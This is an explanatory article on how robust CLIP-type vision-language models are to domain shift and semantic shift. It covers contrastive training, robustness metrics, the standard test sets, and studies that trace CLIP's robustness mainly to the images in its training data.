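# How robust CLIP and other vision-language models are to domain shift and semantic shift

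## What are CLIP, domain shift and semantic shift?

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a family of image-recognition models that OpenAI introduced in 2021. The name also refers to the method used to train them. Earlier recognition models learned from photographs that people had sorted by hand into a fixed set of categories, most often the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset, and could answer only with one of those categories. CLIP learned from web images and the text that accompanied them, and users can give it any list of category names when they use it. Other groups have since trained models in the same way on other data. CLIP-type models are one kind of vision-language model. Another kind, multimodal language models, takes an image as input and answers in free text.

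Researchers became interested in CLIP partly because its accuracy fell less than that of earlier models when the look or source of the images changed. How robust it is depends on the type of change and on how researchers measure the effect.

### How CLIP learns

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the internet. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, a list that began with every word occurring at least 100 times in English Wikipedia. They took at most 20,000 pairs per query to keep the most common subjects from dominating the dataset. Nobody labelled the images for this dataset; the text is whatever accompanied each image online, usually a full sentence describing it in some way.

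CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each is a neural network that turns its input into a list of numbers (a vector). The final layer of each encoder produces vectors with the same number of entries, so any image can be compared with any text. CLIP compares them using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

CLIP's developers first trained a model to predict each image's caption word for word, but it learned slowly because very different texts can accompany similar images. They then switched to the easier task of matching each image in a group to its text. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 real pairs, whose images and texts can form about 1.07 billion possible pairs. Training raises the similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of all the others.

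The contrastive loss puts this into one number, which training makes as small as possible. Let $N$ be the number of pairs in the batch and $s_{ij}$ the cosine similarity between image $i$ and text $j$, so that $s_{ii}$ belongs to a real pair. The loss has two halves:

$$L_{\text{image}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}, \qquad L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ji}/\tau)}$$

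The fraction in the first half is the probability that the model assigns to the correct text for image $i$, out of all $N$ texts in the batch. If that probability is 1, its logarithm is 0 and the image adds nothing to the loss. The lower the probability, the more the image adds. The second half applies the same calculation to the probability of the correct image for a text, out of all $N$ images. The full loss is the average of the two halves.

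The symbol $\tau$ is the temperature. Dividing by a small $\tau$ magnifies the differences between similarities, making the probabilities more uneven. Radford and colleagues had the model learn $\tau$ during training. They started it at 0.07, which multiplies every similarity by about 14, and capped the multiplier at 100 because training became unstable without a limit.

Any image feature that helps the model pick out the right text lowers this loss, whether it belongs to the object, such as the shape of a cow, or to the object's usual surroundings, such as the grass under the cow.

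### How a caption becomes a classifier

Once the encoders can match pictures with texts, they can classify pictures without further training. The user writes a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns each text into a vector. The image encoder turns the picture into a vector too, and the predicted category is the one whose text vector is closest to it.

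The carrier phrase matters because single words are ambiguous. ImageNet contains two kinds of crane, the bird and the machine, and "boxer" may mean a breed of dog or an athlete. Captions are also rarely single words, so a bare label is unlike the text the model learned from. Radford and colleagues often averaged the vectors of many phrasings, using 80 for ImageNet.

To obtain probabilities, CLIP applies a softmax, the same operation that appears inside the loss. If $s_k$ is the similarity between the picture and the text for category $k$, out of $K$ categories, then

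$$p_k = \frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

Suppose a user gives the model a photograph of a dog and three labels. The similarities below are invented for illustration, and the multiplier $1/\tau$ is 100.

| Text | Similarity (invented) | Similarity × 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a dog | 0.27 | 27 | 95.2% |
| a photo of a cat | 0.24 | 24 | 4.7% |
| a photo of a car | 0.18 | 18 | 0.01% |

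A gap of 0.03 between the similarities for dog and cat is enough for near certainty. With the starting temperature of 0.07, the same three similarities would give 52%, 34% and 14%. The temperature doesn't change the ranking, but it strongly affects the apparent confidence.

Now suppose the photograph shows a deer and the labels remain dog, cat and car. All three similarities might be low, say 0.19, 0.17 and 0.15 (again invented). The softmax still produces probabilities that add up to 100%, and "dog" gets 87%, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between the similarities, not on how low they all are. Radford and colleagues list as a limitation that CLIP can choose only from the concepts in the label list.

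The result is mathematically an ordinary linear classifier (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023, *Interpreting CLIP*). Each category has a row of weights, and its score is the product of that row and the image vector. A conventional classifier learns these weights from labelled examples, whereas CLIP's text encoder supplies them. A user can compute them once and reuse them for every image.

This procedure is called zero-shot classification. In older work on computer vision, "zero-shot" referred to categories that were absent from a model's training data. Radford and colleagues use it more broadly, for testing on a dataset that the model was not trained on. CLIP's training data may well include thousands of captioned images of dogs, but no labelled examples from the task in question.

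### Domain shift and semantic shift

*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the two main kinds of change with a self-driving car whose recognition system learned from pictures taken in sunny weather. Domain shift occurs when it snows and the cars on the road look different, though they are still cars. If a deer steps onto the road and "deer" is not among the system's categories, that is semantic shift.

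In domain shift, which many papers call covariate shift, the distribution of images changes but the relation between an image and its correct label does not. In semantic shift, the set of labels changes. Under the strict definition in *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the training and test sets share no categories. A deployed system will more often encounter familiar categories mixed with a few new ones.

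A model should respond differently to domain shift and semantic shift. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), connects domain shift with generalisation, since the old labels still apply and the model should find the correct one. Under semantic shift, no available label is correct, so the model should make no prediction or hand the case to a person. This second task is called unknown-class detection.

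Domain shift and semantic shift vary independently, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) describes them as two separate axes. For a system trained only on photographs of vehicles, a pencil sketch of a deer differs greatly from the training data on both. A detector that rejects anything that looks unusual will reject the deer, but it will also reject a car in the snow. A model trained to ignore unusual appearance may accept the car but also label the deer as a vehicle.

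### What counts as out of distribution for a model trained on the web

Papers on both problems use the term "out of distribution" (OOD). Its meaning is fairly clear for a classifier trained on ImageNet, because the training images are public and fall into 1,000 categories, so anyone can check whether a given sketch or animal resembles them.

This check is hardly possible with CLIP because OpenAI has not released the 400 million training pairs. A collection that broad surely contains sketches, snow and deer. Radford and colleagues write that CLIP does little to solve the brittleness of deep learning and instead relies on the hope that such varied data will make everything "effectively in-distribution". They call this assumption naive and give MNIST, a classic test collection of handwritten digits, as a counterexample, since a search of the training data found almost no images resembling those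 digits.

Researchers have responded with different working definitions. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) observe that it is unclear what "in-distribution" means for such models, so they compare accuracy on two related test sets instead, such as photographs and sketches of the same categories. People recognise both easily, so an ideal model should too, whatever it was trained on. This comparison doesn't require knowing what the model has seen, but a good score on sketches alone can't show whether the model generalised to a new style or had already seen sketches in training. A test has domain contamination when the training data contain images from the supposedly unseen domain.

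In unknown-class detection, the user's label list usually determines which classes count as unknown. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines an image as out of distribution if it belongs to none of the categories on that list, regardless of what the pretraining data contained. If the list is dog, cat and car, a deer counts as unknown even if CLIP can recognize deer.

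Lin and colleagues consider it inadequate to define out-of-distribution objects by category when a model has an open vocabulary. They propose asking whether training covered an object's meaning well enough, and they count objects as out of distribution if they are incidental to a scene or appear in an abnormal form. This fits how captions work, since people rarely mention incidental objects, such as a bin at the edge of a holiday photograph. But Lin and colleagues find such objects at scale by using the scores of contrastive models, followed by human checks, so their category ends up close to "things that models of this kind match poorly", which is useful to test but different from novelty.

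### Effective and relative robustness

Comparing models only by their accuracy on shifted images is a misleading way to measure robustness to domain shift. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two models. The first scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while the second scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores one point higher on the shifted test because it is a better classifier in general, but its accuracy drops 14 points between the two tests, compared with 5 for the first.

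Their remedy is to ask how well a model does compared with what its standard accuracy would lead one to expect. They take a large set of ordinary ImageNet models, trained without any special measures for robustness, and plot the accuracy of each on the two tests. The points fall close to a line. Effective robustness is the height of a new model above that line:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

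Here $\beta$ is the accuracy that the line predicts. If the line predicts 40% on the shifted test and the model scores 60%, its effective robustness is 20 percentage points. A model on the line has zero effective robustness, however accurate it is.

The line is straight only after a change of scale. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) convert each accuracy $x$ to its logit, $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The line has slope $w$ and intercept $b$ on that scale. To continue the example with invented values, suppose the model scores 75% on the standard test, with $w = 1$ and $b = -1.5$. The logit of 0.75 is about 1.1, so the line gives about $-0.4$, which converts back to the predicted 40%.

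This model's accuracy still drops from 75% to 60%. Effective robustness measures an advantage over ordinary models, so a model can have a large value and still lose a lot of accuracy. Crabbé and colleagues therefore also report a simpler figure, the share of standard accuracy that the model keeps under the shift, which here is 60/75, or 80%.

Relative robustness is a model's accuracy on the shifted test after a modification, such as further training, minus its accuracy on that test before. Taori and colleagues want both effective and relative robustness to be positive, because a modification can increase effective robustness while making the model worse on both tests. If the model in the example had scored 63% on the shifted images before someone modified it, its relative robustness would be minus 3 points, even though it is 20 points above the line.

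A weakness of effective robustness is that its prediction depends on which test serves as the standard. Shi and colleagues point out that a model tends to score lower on a standard test that does not match its training data. The line then predicts a low accuracy under shift as well, which the model can more easily exceed. CLIP was not trained on ImageNet as the baseline models were, so this mismatch could account for some of its height above an ImageNet line.

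### FPR95 and AUROC

Unknown-class detection needs other measures. In *NegRefine* (2025), a CLIP-based detector gives each image a score, which is higher if the image seems to belong to a class on the label list, and accepts images that score at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold admits more images from both known and unknown classes.

FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, measures one point on this trade-off, and lower values are better. *In or Out?* (2023) defines it as the share of unknown-class images the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class images. If the detector accepts 300 of 1,000 unknown-class images, FPR95 is 30%.

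AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen known image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unknown one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two known images score 0.9 and 0.6 and two unknown images score 0.7 and 0.3, the known image scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 75%. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

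Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that papers differ in which class they treat as "positive". The definition above treats known images as positive. If unknown images are positive instead, FPR95 is the share of known images wrongly flagged as unknown when the detector catches 95% of the unknown ones, so the two numbers are not comparable. They also caution that AUROC measures only how much the scores of known and unknown images overlap. A detector can rank nearly every pair correctly but leave such a small gap between the two groups that a slightly misplaced threshold causes many errors.

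### The test sets

Most tests of CLIP's robustness compare its performance on ImageNet with its performance on datasets that share some or all of ImageNet's categories. Taori and colleagues divide these datasets into natural shifts, which are unmodified images from another source, and synthetic shifts, which are existing images altered by computer. Researchers use DomainNet and PACS somewhat differently, typically training a model on some of the styles in a dataset and testing it on another.

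| Test set | Contents |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | Photographs in 1,000 categories, with about 1.28 million labelled images for training. |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs that repeat the original ImageNet collection process as closely as possible. |
| ImageNet-R | Renditions, such as paintings and sculptures, of 200 ImageNet categories. |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches of objects from the ImageNet categories. |
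| ImageNet-A | Photographs in 200 categories that an ordinary ImageNet model, a ResNet-50, got wrong. |
| ObjectNet | Objects against unusual backgrounds, rotated or seen from odd angles; 113 of its categories overlap with ImageNet. |
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet pictures with artificial noise, blur, weather effects or compression. |
| DomainNet | Images of 345 categories in six styles, among them photographs, paintings, clip art and quick drawings. |
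| PACS | Seven categories, each as photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. |
| CIFAR-10-C | The same kinds of artificial damage as in ImageNet-C, on the tiny ten-category images of CIFAR-10. |

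## How much more robust than earlier models was CLIP, and why?

### The comparison with a ResNet-101

Radford and colleagues compared their best CLIP model with a ResNet-101, a conventional neural network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Both models classify 76.2% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, though CLIP does so zero-shot. Higher ImageNet accuracy therefore can't explain a difference between them on another test set.

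| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | +51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | +74.4 |

CLIP beats ResNet-101 on every shifted test set, but its largest lead, on ImageNet-A, is partly due to how that test set was built. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so ResNet-101, a deeper network of the same design, is bound to do badly on it. CLIP scores higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet itself because ImageNet-R has only 200 categories, which leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from.

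ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-Sketch cover the same 1,000 categories as ImageNet, so subtracting a model's accuracy on either one from its ImageNet accuracy shows how much it loses. On ImageNetV2, the ResNet-101 loses 11.9 points and CLIP loses 6.1, about half as much. On ImageNet-Sketch, the ResNet-101 loses 51 points and CLIP loses 16, about a third as much.

The paper's best-known result is that zero-shot CLIP shrinks the "robustness gap" by up to 75%. The gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on ImageNet and its average accuracy on seven shifted test sets, namely the five in the table and two made of video frames (Youtube-BB and ImageNet-Vid). If a conventional model lost 40 points, a 75% reduction would leave a loss of 10. The 75% figure is the upper end of the range for the CLIP models, not a typical value for every model or test set.

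Copies of the test images in CLIP's training data could have inflated these scores. Radford and colleagues ran a duplicate detector on 35 test datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%. The overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the largest increase was 0.6 points, on a collection of bird photographs. ObjectNet can't overlap because its pictures are newer than the training data. Duplicates therefore explain very little of CLIP's lead, although other drawings and paintings in the training data could still have helped.

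### What CLIP's developers doubted

In its post on CLIP, OpenAI conjectures that conventional models do so much worse outside ImageNet because they "cheat" by learning whatever raises accuracy on that one benchmark, including patterns that hold nowhere else. Zero-shot CLIP can't pick up such patterns from the benchmark because it hasn't trained on it. To check this explanation, OpenAI fitted a linear classifier on top of CLIP using ImageNet's labels. This raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by almost 10 points but brought no average gain on the seven shifted test sets.

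Radford and colleagues are more careful in the paper, where they point out that a zero-shot model can still rely on a misleading pattern that appears in both its training data and the test set. They also warn that the comparison with the ResNet-101 does not prove that training on ImageNet causes fragility. CLIP also had much more varied training data and learned from language, and either difference could have made it robust.

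OpenAI reports that zero-shot CLIP classifies 88% of MNIST's handwritten digits correctly, compared with 99.75% for humans. CLIP's training data contained hardly any images like these. The model had learned to read text in images fairly well, but this skill carried over poorly to handwritten digits.

The robustness results also concern one task, naming common objects. CLIP did only slightly better than guessing at counting objects or judging how close the nearest car was, and it had trouble telling apart car models, aircraft variants and flower species.

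### Five candidate causes

CLIP differs from a conventional classifier in several ways, so the 2021 comparison can't show which of them matter for robustness. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tried to separate their effects in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. Radford and colleagues had already found that network architecture and size didn't affect the robustness of their CLIP models. The remaining possible causes were the amount of training data, the kind of images in it, the use of language during training, the text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

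**Amount of data.** Earlier experiments had largely ruled out the amount of training data alone as the explanation. When researchers remove training images at random, the model becomes less accurate on both the standard and the shifted test, but it stays on the same line and its effective robustness doesn't change. Adding more images of the same kind therefore raises accuracy under shift only as much as the line predicts. Taori and colleagues had also found that the accurate models well above the ImageNet line had mostly trained on far more data than ImageNet contains, but other models with extra data showed no such advantage.

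To test fairly whether learning from language makes a model more robust, researchers need two models trained on the same images, one with captions and one with category labels. No suitable dataset existed, so Fang and colleagues built one, ImageNet-Captions. Many ImageNet photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and an old ImageNet release included their web addresses. The team used these addresses to recover the title, description and tags that the photographers had written for 463,622 of ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million training images. For 94% of these images, the text contained the name of the image's category.

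They then trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the pictures and their captions. For comparison, they trained the same image encoder as an ordinary classifier on the same pictures with ImageNet's labels. On most of the shifted test sets, the results of the two kinds of model fell along roughly the same line, so learning from captions had brought no effective robustness. Neither kind came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

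Half a million captions might be too few for a text encoder to learn much about language, so Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million texts. They trained the image encoder from scratch and either kept the text encoder fixed or continued training it. Accuracy rose in both versions, but effective robustness again did not change.

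**Kind of images.** The opposite experiment removes most of the language and keeps the images. Fang and colleagues took an image encoder trained with SimCLR on only the pictures from YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP-style training produces effective robustness. SimCLR uses no text. It trains the encoder to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same picture and different vectors to different pictures.

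To turn this encoder into a classifier, they searched the YFCC captions for the names of ImageNet categories. If a caption contained exactly one category name, they labelled the picture with that category. They discarded all other pictures. This left 1.7 million labelled pictures, about 11% of the set, on which they fine-tuned the encoder as an ordinary classifier with no text encoder.

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on shifted test sets |
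|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| SimCLR, then ordinary classification | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Both models are only modestly robust, keeping about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy under the shifts. Their effective robustness is also similar, so a model can evidently match the robustness of CLIP training on this dataset with almost no language.

The classifier depended on the earlier SimCLR training. A version trained from scratch on the 1.7 million labelled pictures was so much less accurate that Fang and colleagues found it hard to compare with CLIP. The labels still came from the captions, though only through a search for matching words.

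**Prompts at test time.** In more than a hundred trials on a trained CLIP model, Fang and colleagues varied the category names, the phrases around them (sometimes using random words), and the number of phrases and synonyms. Accuracy varied considerably, and a few prompts increased effective robustness, but only by making the model much less accurate. Mixing the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect, because guessing is equally inaccurate on every test set and so doesn't get worse under a shift.

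Text labels do help when a test set's categories match ImageNet's poorly. Youtube-BB has a category "person", which ImageNet lacks, so an ImageNet classifier has to use its categories for baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers instead. When Radford and colleagues gave CLIP the test set's own category names, its accuracy rose by 26.9 points on Youtube-BB, 8.3 on ImageNet-Vid and 2.3 on ObjectNet, and did not change on the other shifted sets. This is a practical advantage, but it comes from a better label list and doesn't mean that CLIP handles unfamiliar images better.

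**The contrastive loss.** SimCLR and several related methods also train by comparing images, but without captions. Fang and colleagues tested versions trained on ImageNet and found little or no effective robustness in any of them.

This leaves the kind of images in the training data as the main cause of CLIP's greater robustness. Language helps indirectly, because developers can use captions instead of labelling images themselves, which makes it practical to train on a wide range of web images.

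### Could language still help?

Fang and colleagues found some evidence that the extra detail in captions does not make models more robust. Captions can mention colours, parts or surroundings that a category label leaves out, which might plausibly help a model separate an object from its usual setting. To test this, they replaced the ImageNet-Captions texts with a bare template such as "A photo of a payphone", which removes everything except the category. ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 50.5%, close to the 48.7% of the ordinary classifier. Models trained with templates were no more robust than the others, and the fuller captions gave no advantage in robustness over the templates.

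But Flickr captions are a poor test of what a good description could do. One ImageNet-Captions picture, which ImageNet labels as a payphone, is titled "A Phone Call at Night", and its description begins with the photographer's thoughts about telephones. Text like this gives little information about shape or background. The caption-trained models were also far less accurate than OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on nearly a thousand times as many image-text pairs. The experiments make it unlikely that ordinary web captions are the main source of CLIP's robustness, but they don't show whether detailed, accurate descriptions would add to it at a larger scale.

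### Why mixing data sources did not add up

If varied training data makes CLIP robust, combining several sources should make it more so. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with six collections of captioned images: YFCC (from Flickr), LAION and Conceptual Captions (both from the wider web), RedCaps (from Reddit), WIT (from Wikipedia) and Shutterstock (stock photos). Each contributed between 5 and 15 million image-caption pairs. They trained CLIP models with the same image encoder on each collection, varying the amount of data and the length of training. This gave each collection its own line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under shift.

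No collection was best on every test set. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch, while those trained on RedCaps had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, which shows objects against odd backgrounds and from odd angles. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were well ahead of the rest on ImageNet-R. On ImageNetV2, which closely resembles the original ImageNet, all six collections produced nearly the same trend line. These models' robustness therefore depends on the type of shift, and a collection with more drawings may simply give models an advantage on drawings.

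Nguyen and colleagues then trained models on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. The line for these models lay between the lines for models trained on 15 million pairs from either source alone, so on each shifted test set they were less robust than models trained on the better source. As the proportions changed in steps, the line moved smoothly from one source's line to the other's.

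Nguyen and colleagues also trained on all 30 million pairs, to check whether the result arose only because each source contributed fewer pairs to a mixture fixed at 15 million. The larger dataset gave practically the same line as the half-and-half mixture of 15 million. So did averaging the outputs of two finished models, one trained on each source. Developers can therefore use this averaging to estimate, with little extra compute, how robust a model trained on a mixture would be before training it.

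These results weaken the case that diverse training data explains CLIP's robustness. The mixture of YFCC and LAION is more varied than either source, yet models trained on it were less robust than models trained on the better source alone. Robustness to a particular shift seems to depend on the proportion of training images that help with that shift, which falls when other material is added. The experiments used a ResNet-50 encoder and at most tens of millions of pairs, so they don't show directly what happens with 400 million. But they suggest that collecting more of the web indiscriminately is an inefficient way to make a model robust.

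### What remains after a change of reference

All of these studies measure effective robustness from an ImageNet baseline. Shi and colleagues showed how much this choice matters by comparing ImageNet classifiers with CLIP models trained on YFCC. With ImageNet as the standard test and ImageNetV2 as the shifted one, the YFCC models mostly appeared more robust. Shi and colleagues then made a second standard test from YFCC pictures, which they labelled by matching captions to ImageNet categories. With this standard test and the same models and shifted images, the ImageNet models appeared more robust over most of the range.

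The reversal comes from the mismatch between a model's training data and the standard test. To correct for it, Shi and colleagues predict shifted accuracy from two standard tests at once, one for each kind of training data. If a model's accuracies on them are $x$ and $y$, the predicted accuracy $\beta$ satisfies

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x,y) = w_x \operatorname{logit}(x) + w_y \operatorname{logit}(y) + b$$

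The weights $w_x$ and $w_y$ and the constant $b$ come from fitting the formula to about a hundred models, some trained on a mixture of the two datasets. The fit is now a plane instead of a straight line. A model trained on LAION may do poorly on ImageNet, but its good score on LAION pictures now raises the prediction it has to beat.

For CLIP models trained on 15 million LAION pairs, the average effective robustness changed as follows, in percentage points:

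| Shifted test set | ImageNet as the only standard | ImageNet and LAION as standards |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 9.48 | −0.65 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 4.24 | 1.77 |
| Average | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The average for YFCC models fell from 2.59 to 0.77 points. Adding a second input to a formula inevitably improves its fit somewhat, but this improvement is very large. ImageNet accuracy alone accounted for 22% of the variation among models on ImageNet-R, and the two accuracies together accounted for 98%.

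Shi and colleagues also applied the formula to models they had not used to fit it, including larger LAION models from OpenCLIP, an open-source reproduction of CLIP. Their average effective robustness fell from 22.6 to 1.3 points. On ImageNet-Sketch it fell from 38.9 points to slightly below zero, but on ImageNet-R 7.5 of the original 39.8 points remained.

The correction does not change CLIP's accuracy. Someone who needs a model to classify sketches still gains 35 points by choosing CLIP over the ResNet-101. But the correction removes most of the evidence that CLIP generalises further beyond its training data than a conventional classifier does. This agrees with Fang and colleagues that the training method seems to contribute very little. Shi and colleagues go further and conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no general advantage in effective robustness once the standard tests match the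 training data.

That conclusion has two limits. The method requires known training data, so nobody can apply it properly to OpenAI's CLIP, the model behind the 2021 results. It also assumes that the two standard tests are much more like each other than like the shifted images. If LAION contains many drawings, a standard test made from it will contain some too, and part of the skill at recognising drawings will count as ordinary accuracy. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that sketches and renditions may no longer be out of distribution for models trained on the web. In that case, the corrected figure of zero means that the models perform as expected given their data, which is a weaker claim than that they can't generalise to new styles.

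### What robust models have in common internally

Being able to recognise a robust model by examining its internals would be useful when its training data are secret. Crabbé and colleagues looked for internal signs of robustness in 16 robust CLIP image encoders, trained on six datasets. They compared these with less robust models of the same architectures, including versions fine-tuned on ImageNet, classifiers trained only on ImageNet, and the ImageNet-Captions models from Fang and colleagues. They kept ImageNet as the reference because the correction by Shi and colleagues would have left no clear difference in robustness to explain.

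In many of the robust models, a few entries of the image vector were far larger than the rest. Crabbé and colleagues call these outlier features and detect them through kurtosis, a measure of how much extreme values dominate a set of numbers. For an image vector $h$ with $d$ entries, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

$$\text{kurtosis}(h) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

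Numbers drawn from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of about 3. Kurtosis is very sensitive to outliers because it uses the fourth power. For example, a vector with 99 zeros and a single 10 has a kurtosis of about 98. Crabbé and colleagues averaged kurtosis over ImageNet's test images. Every architecture included robust CLIP models with values far above 3, while the ImageNet-Captions models and the classifiers trained on ImageNet stayed close to 3. Fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered both kurtosis and robustness.

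Some robust models had no outlier features, so their absence is weak evidence that a model isn't robust. Their presence is more informative, at least among these models, but the correlation doesn't show that outlier features make a model robust. It also depends on the same ImageNet baseline that Shi and colleagues criticise.

An encoder could produce large entries that have little effect on the classifier's scores. To check this, Crabbé and colleagues looked for directions in the vector space that were both prominent in the image vectors and important for those scores. Every robust zero-shot model had at least one direction that stood out strongly, so the outlier features appear to influence predictions. But some less robust models also had such directions, which makes them a poorer indicator of robustness than kurtosis.

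Crabbé and colleagues also counted how many distinct human concepts each encoder represents. The count was high for the robust CLIP models, but also for the ImageNet-Captions models, which are not robust. Crabbé and colleagues therefore suggest that the richer set of concepts comes from learning with language and do not treat it as a sign of robustness.

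## Does CLIP recognise objects in styles it was not trained on?

The kind of images in CLIP's training data seems to explain most of its robustness, but this doesn't show whether CLIP learned to recognise objects in drawings by training on photographs or on other drawings. To test this, researchers need to control the training data, so they have trained new CLIP models on edited versions of LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned web images.

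### Removing the images closest to the tests

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) suspected that LAION contains pictures very similar to the test images. They measured similarity as the cosine similarity between CLIP image embeddings. A LAION-trained model classified up to 69% of test sketches correctly when LAION contained a near-identical picture (similarity close to 1), but only 35% when the closest picture had a similarity of 0.38. This correlation alone doesn't show that the similar pictures caused the higher accuracy, because an ordinary sketch of a common object is probably both easier to recognise and more likely to have a match online.

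They therefore removed similar pictures and retrained the model. Removing only near-duplicates would have changed little, since just 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have one in LAION. Removing everything similar would have been unfair to CLIP, because ImageNet's training photographs also resemble the test images to some degree. Mayilvahanan and colleagues instead made LAION as dissimilar to the tests as ImageNet is. If $s(t,x)$ is the similarity between test image $t$ and training image $x$, the limit for each test image is

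$$g(t) = \max_{x \,\in\, \text{ImageNet}} s(t,x)$$

They deleted a LAION image if its similarity to any test image $t$ exceeded $g(t)$. Suppose the ImageNet photograph most similar to a sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6 to it, so $g(t) = 0.6$. Every LAION image with a similarity above 0.6 to that sketch is then deleted, whether it is a copy or a different dog drawn in much the same way.

The team started from LAION-200M, which is LAION-400M with its many duplicates removed, and added ImageNet's training photographs with simple captions. They pruned this collection for each of six test sets separately and for all six together, then trained a CLIP model from scratch on each pruned version. The table gives the accuracy of some of these models.

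| Training data | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | none | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Pruned for all six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on that test by 5.4 points, and pruning for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.4 points. The other four test sets consist mostly of photographs. Pruning for any one of them removed fewer than 400,000 images and changed accuracy on that test set by less than half a point.

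An ordinary ImageNet model with 68% accuracy on ImageNet would score roughly 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP scored 44.8% when trained on a dataset pruned so that its closest images were no more like the test sketches than ImageNet's are. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close matches in the training data account for only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

They also did the reverse, deleting the images least similar to the test sets. A model trained on the remaining 100 million images roughly matched one trained on LAION-200M, so about half of that collection added nothing measurable on these tests. Because the images were chosen using the test sets, this model's scores can't count as evidence of generalisation.

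Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge that the pruning had a major limitation. It removed sketches that closely resembled a test sketch, but sketches of other animals and objects stayed in the training data, so the model had still seen the style. Removing the style altogether would require a classifier that can recognise any sketch. In 2023 the team doubted that anyone could define that category cleanly, and asked, for example, whether it should include tattoos.

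### Sorting LAION into photographs and renditions

A year later, the same group and two additional authors built such a classifier for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). It separates natural images from renditions by texture. Images that preserve fine surface detail, such as fur or wood grain, count as natural, and in practice most of these are photographs. Images with flat or simplified texture count as renditions. A third class, "ambiguous", covers images with elements of both, such as a photograph of a tattooed arm, and images that fit neither.

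One author labelled 19,000 random LAION images by this rule. When two others relabelled 3,000 of them, the majority vote agreed with the original label 93% of the time. The team then trained several classifiers on these labels and chose one to find photographs and another to find renditions.

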